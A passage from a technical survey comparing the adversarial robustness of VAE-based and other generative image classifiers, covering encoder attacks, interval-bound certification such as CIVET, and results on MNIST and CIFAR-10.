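Adversarial training does better in every comparison, slightly on digits and by more than 30 points on clothing. An accuracy of 85.8% on MNIST would still be remarkable for this kind of classifier, since ABS works on the same principle and all attacks combined reduced it to 8% at the same budget. A GAN may draw sharper edges than a VAE, which would leave an $L_\infty$ attacker fewer grey pixels to exploit, but a weak attack could also explain the difference.

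Alirezaei and Tasdizen did adapt the attack to the classifier's structure. They show that the gradient of the reconstruction distance contains the difference between the image and its reconstruction, so it remains usable even if the search itself gives no useful gradient. They then maximise the loss

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c\neq y}\max\big(0,\;1-S_y+S_c\big),$$

where $S_c$ is the negative of the inversion loss for label $c$.

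This loss gives the attack no gradient to follow when the correct label leads every other label by more than 1, because every term is then zero. Leads that large are plausible on MNIST, where two reconstructions that differ from black to white on just nine pixels are a distance of 3 apart. PGD beats single-step FGSM by only 0.6 points on MNIST, which is consistent with the attack stalling. When several terms are nonzero, the loss also pulls the image towards several wrong digits at once. An attack that targeted one wrong label at a time, without the cutoff at 1, would be a better test.

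### Attacks on the encoder

GBZ and its relatives use an encoder instead of a search, which gives the attacker another target. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, demonstrated three ways to attack a VAE that has no classification task at all. Their attacks make the VAE reconstruct a different image from the one it receives:

- The first attaches a classifier to the encoder's output and attacks that classifier, which moves the code indirectly.
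- The second uses the VAE's own training loss to make the reconstruction resemble a chosen target image.
- The third moves the code itself towards the code of the target image.

In a simple form, the attack on the code solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\lVert \mu(x+\delta)-\mu(x_t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the encoder's mean and $x_t$ the target. It has the same form as the feature-matching attack on GBZ, with the encoder in place of VGG16. The attacks worked on digits, house numbers and photographs of faces, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites them as a warning against favouring generative models as a defence. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle also published attacks on VAEs in 2018.

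Maggipinto and colleagues saw the same effect in their classifier, which has GBZ's factorisation. When PGD made the classifier label a 0 as a 6, the image decoder's output also looked something like a 6. The perturbation had moved the code into another digit's region, and both the image and label decoders used the new code. They concluded that the encoder's codes are not robust.

In the versions with a sparsity penalty, a simple detector trained on the reconstruction error, the mismatch between an input and its reconstruction, distinguished clean from attacked images with 95% to 99% accuracy on MNIST and 64% to 85% on Fashion-MNIST. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so they did not test the detector against an attacker who also tries to keep the reconstruction error low.

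### Why a stable encoder is not enough

An obvious remedy is to make the encoder smoother, so that a small change to the image can only produce a small change to the code. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $M$ if

$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \le M\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs, and $M$ is the smallest number for which this holds. If the encoder's mean has constant 2 and the $L_2$ budget is 1.5, no attack can move the mean by more than 3.

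A classifier that scores images with an encoder needs this kind of stability, at least along the latent directions that affect its decoders. Without it, an attacker can lower the correct label's score just by making the encoder output a poor $z$.

But the decoders can amplify a small movement of the code. Suppose the label decoder gives the correct label a lead of 9.2 over a rival, as in the earlier example for GBZ. If moving $z$ by one unit changes that lead by at most 0.5, a movement of 3 reduces it by at most 1.5 and the correct label stays ahead. If one unit can change the lead by 5, the same movement can reduce it by 15, which is enough to put the rival ahead.

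The image also affects the score directly. Even if the codes do not move, an attacker can move the pixels towards a rival class's reconstruction, which is how ABS can fail without an encoder to attack. Stability helps only if the codes of different classes also stay far enough apart. An encoder that gives every image the same code is perfectly stable, but that code contains no information about the label.

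### Bounds on the likelihood

Proving a limit on the damage that any perturbation within a budget can do requires a mathematical bound on the networks' outputs. In *Provably Robust Deep Generative Models*, Condessa and Kolter (2020) used interval bound propagation to train a VAE with such bounds.

The method starts with an interval for each pixel, from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$, and computes an interval for every unit of the network in turn. Suppose a unit computes $2a-3b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest value is $2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1$ and its largest is $2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9$. If the unit then sets negative values to zero, the interval becomes 0 to 0.9.

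The bounds are valid but usually too wide, because the method does not track how units depend on each other. If two units both compute $a$, which lies in an interval of width 0.2, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the method returns an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width can become very large over many layers, so the network has to learn weights that keep the intervals narrow.

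For a VAE, the calculation runs through the whole model:

1. The intervals for the pixels give intervals for the encoder's mean and standard deviation, and from these an upper limit on the KL term.
2. For a given noise draw, they also give an interval for each coordinate of $z$.
3. The decoder turns these into an interval for each reconstructed pixel, and hence a largest possible squared error.

The worst KL term and the worst squared error together give a number $\underline{\mathcal{L}}(x)$ that the ELBO cannot fall below for any allowed perturbation:

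$$\underline{\mathcal{L}}(x) \le \mathrm{ELBO}(x+\delta) \le \log p(x+\delta).$$

Condessa and Kolter train the VAE to raise this lower limit instead of the ordinary ELBO. The formula still includes an average over the noise, which they estimate from random draws during training.

They also ran a white-box attack that used PGD to lower the ELBO, the quantity the bound covers. On sample MNIST digits at a budget of 0.1, an ordinary VAE's ELBO fell from −28.3 to −114.0. The VAE trained for that budget started lower, at −41.3, but fell only to −50.1. Its average guaranteed lower limit over the full test set was −54.5, so the bound is fairly tight on digits.

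Quality fell much more on CIFAR-10. Training for a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, lowered the ELBO on clean images from −76 to −139, and the guaranteed lower limit was −297. The generated samples became blurry.

The guarantee covers the likelihood of an image, not its predicted label. It rules out attacks that make a normal image look improbable, such as the one Pope and colleagues ran on GLOW. It does not cover attacks that make an abnormal image look probable, which Condessa and Kolter leave to future work. To guarantee a label $y$, one would have to show that its lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every rival:

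$$\underline{\ell}_y > \overline{\ell}_c \quad\text{for every } c\neq y.$$

A guarantee needs both a lower limit on the correct class's score and an upper limit on the other classes' scores. If the correct class's score cannot fall below −54 but a perturbation can raise another class's score from −70 to −50, the classifier can still get the digit wrong.

Interval bounds could also provide the missing upper bound on each class's score in a classifier that uses ELBOs as scores, because they limit how small the reconstruction error can become. The paper's formula for that limit would first need a correction. It takes the smaller of the two squared endpoints, so for an interval from −1 to 2 it gives 1, although the smallest possible square is 0. The guarantee on the likelihood needs only the largest square, so this error does not affect it.

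### Bounds on the reconstruction

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proposed CIVET, a method that bounds the reconstruction error. Interval bounds again give ranges for the encoder's mean and standard deviation. CIVET then builds a box in latent space that contains at least a chosen share of the draws, such as 95%, whatever perturbation the attacker picks. The decoder's largest error in this box therefore bounds the reconstruction error with at least that probability.

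Suppose that, in one dimension, an attacker can move the mean between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation is at most 0.2. A box from 0.56 to 1.44 then contains at least 95% of the draws for every allowed mean. With 32 latent coordinates, the box must be wider, because its range in each coordinate must contain about 99.8% of that coordinate's draws to give 95% overall. Training uses three boxes, covering 65%, 80% and 95% of the draws, and minimises a weighted sum of their worst errors.

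Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with ordinary training, with PGD adversarial training, and with an earlier method by Barrett and colleagues that limits the networks' Lipschitz constants and fixes the latent variance. They ran two white-box attacks made for VAEs. One moves the latent distribution as far as possible, and the other tries to damage the reconstruction as much as possible. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

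| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Training | No attack | Latent attack | Maximum damage attack | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 0.0025 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0093 | 0.0760 |
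| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0112 | 0.0178 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

An attack can multiply an ordinary VAE's error by 20 or more, and all three alternatives greatly reduce the damage. The Lipschitz limits raise the error most on clean photographs, nearly tripling it. CIVET gives the best guarantees in the table except on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the Lipschitz method's guarantee is slightly better. CIVET took 296 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 for ordinary training.

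The PGD row for CIFAR-10 also shows why the guarantees are useful, since a proven limit does not depend on how well an attack searches. The maximum damage attack reached an error of only 0.0093, while the latent attack reached 0.0173 without directly aiming for a large error. The first attack must therefore have missed perturbations available to it.

CIVET does not classify images, so these results do not include accuracy under attack, and it cannot be derived directly from them. In a ten-class classifier with one VAE per class, CIVET could keep the correct VAE's error low under attack, but the correct label also requires the other nine VAEs to have higher errors. The training objective does not keep those errors high, and a VAE that reconstructs perturbed images well may also reconstruct images of other classes well.

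### Adversarial training for a generative classifier

Li and colleagues had suggested a generative counterpart of adversarial training. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, built one without a VAE. The classifier consists of ten networks, one per CIFAR-10 class. Network $k$ learns to tell clean images of its own class from images of the other classes that an attacker has altered to resemble class $k$. With $D_k(x)$ as the probability that the network assigns to its own class, training maximises

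$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}\big[\log D_k(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\setminus k}}\Big[\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\log\big(1-D_k(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution of class $k$ and $p_{\setminus k}$ that of the other classes. A further version also perturbs the images of class $k$.

Yin treats $d_k(x)$, the network's output before the final sigmoid, as the log-density of class $k$ up to a constant, and predicts the class with the largest $d_k(x)+c_k$. The constants $c_k$ correct for differences in scale between the networks, but they only raised clean accuracy from 88.12% to 88.15%.

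This is a generative classifier in a looser sense than GBZ or ABS. Without the perturbations, the best possible $d_k$ would be the log ratio of the density of class $k$ to that of the other classes, which is also what a discriminative network learns when trained to separate one class from the rest. The perturbations do make the networks better at generating images. Samples that Yin produced by raising a network's output had an FID of 50, compared with 62 for samples from an adversarially trained softmax network.

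| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.5 in $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Yin's generative classifier | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Adversarially trained softmax network | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The generative classifier's lead grew at larger budgets, even though its training used a smaller budget, 0.3 instead of 0.5.

Yin adapted the attack to the classifier, following Tramèr and colleagues' attack on an earlier classifier of this kind. For each wrong class, PGD perturbs the input to maximize that class's output, and the attacker keeps the perturbation with the highest output. This avoids the softmax loss, which works poorly on these networks. However, the attack's objective does not include lowering the correct class's output. Maximizing the difference $d_k(x)-d_y(x)$ would target the actual decision and might find more errors.

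A lead of 2.1 points is therefore weak evidence of an advantage, especially because Yin attacked the two classifiers with different losses and used the test set to decide when to stop training. But the result shows that a classifier built from class-by-class scores can come close to an adversarially trained softmax network when its training includes attacks.

### How the results compare on CIFAR-10

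Adversarially trained networks are usually compared by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In the 2023 comparison in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, the best of these networks had about 70.9% accuracy, give or take four points. The current record should be roughly 70.9% or higher, because the best published result can only improve.

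Several VAE-based classifiers can be compared with this figure even though nobody ran AutoAttack on them. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. GFZ, GFY and the preliminary version of ABS all have clean accuracy well below 70.9%, as does Deep CAMA, which classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

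GBZ on VGG16 features has high clean accuracy, but the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to less than 5% at the same norm and budget.

CIVET's guarantees at 8/255 are for reconstruction error, and Condessa and Kolter's are for likelihood. Generator inversion has results only for small greyscale images, and Yin's classifier, which is not a VAE, has results only in $L_2$. The hybrid causal classifier is the only VAE-based design here that has high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but no published result from an attack designed for it. Comparing it with adversarially trained networks would require an attack that uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, averages over the draws of $z$ and $m$, and targets the pixel and feature terms of its score together.
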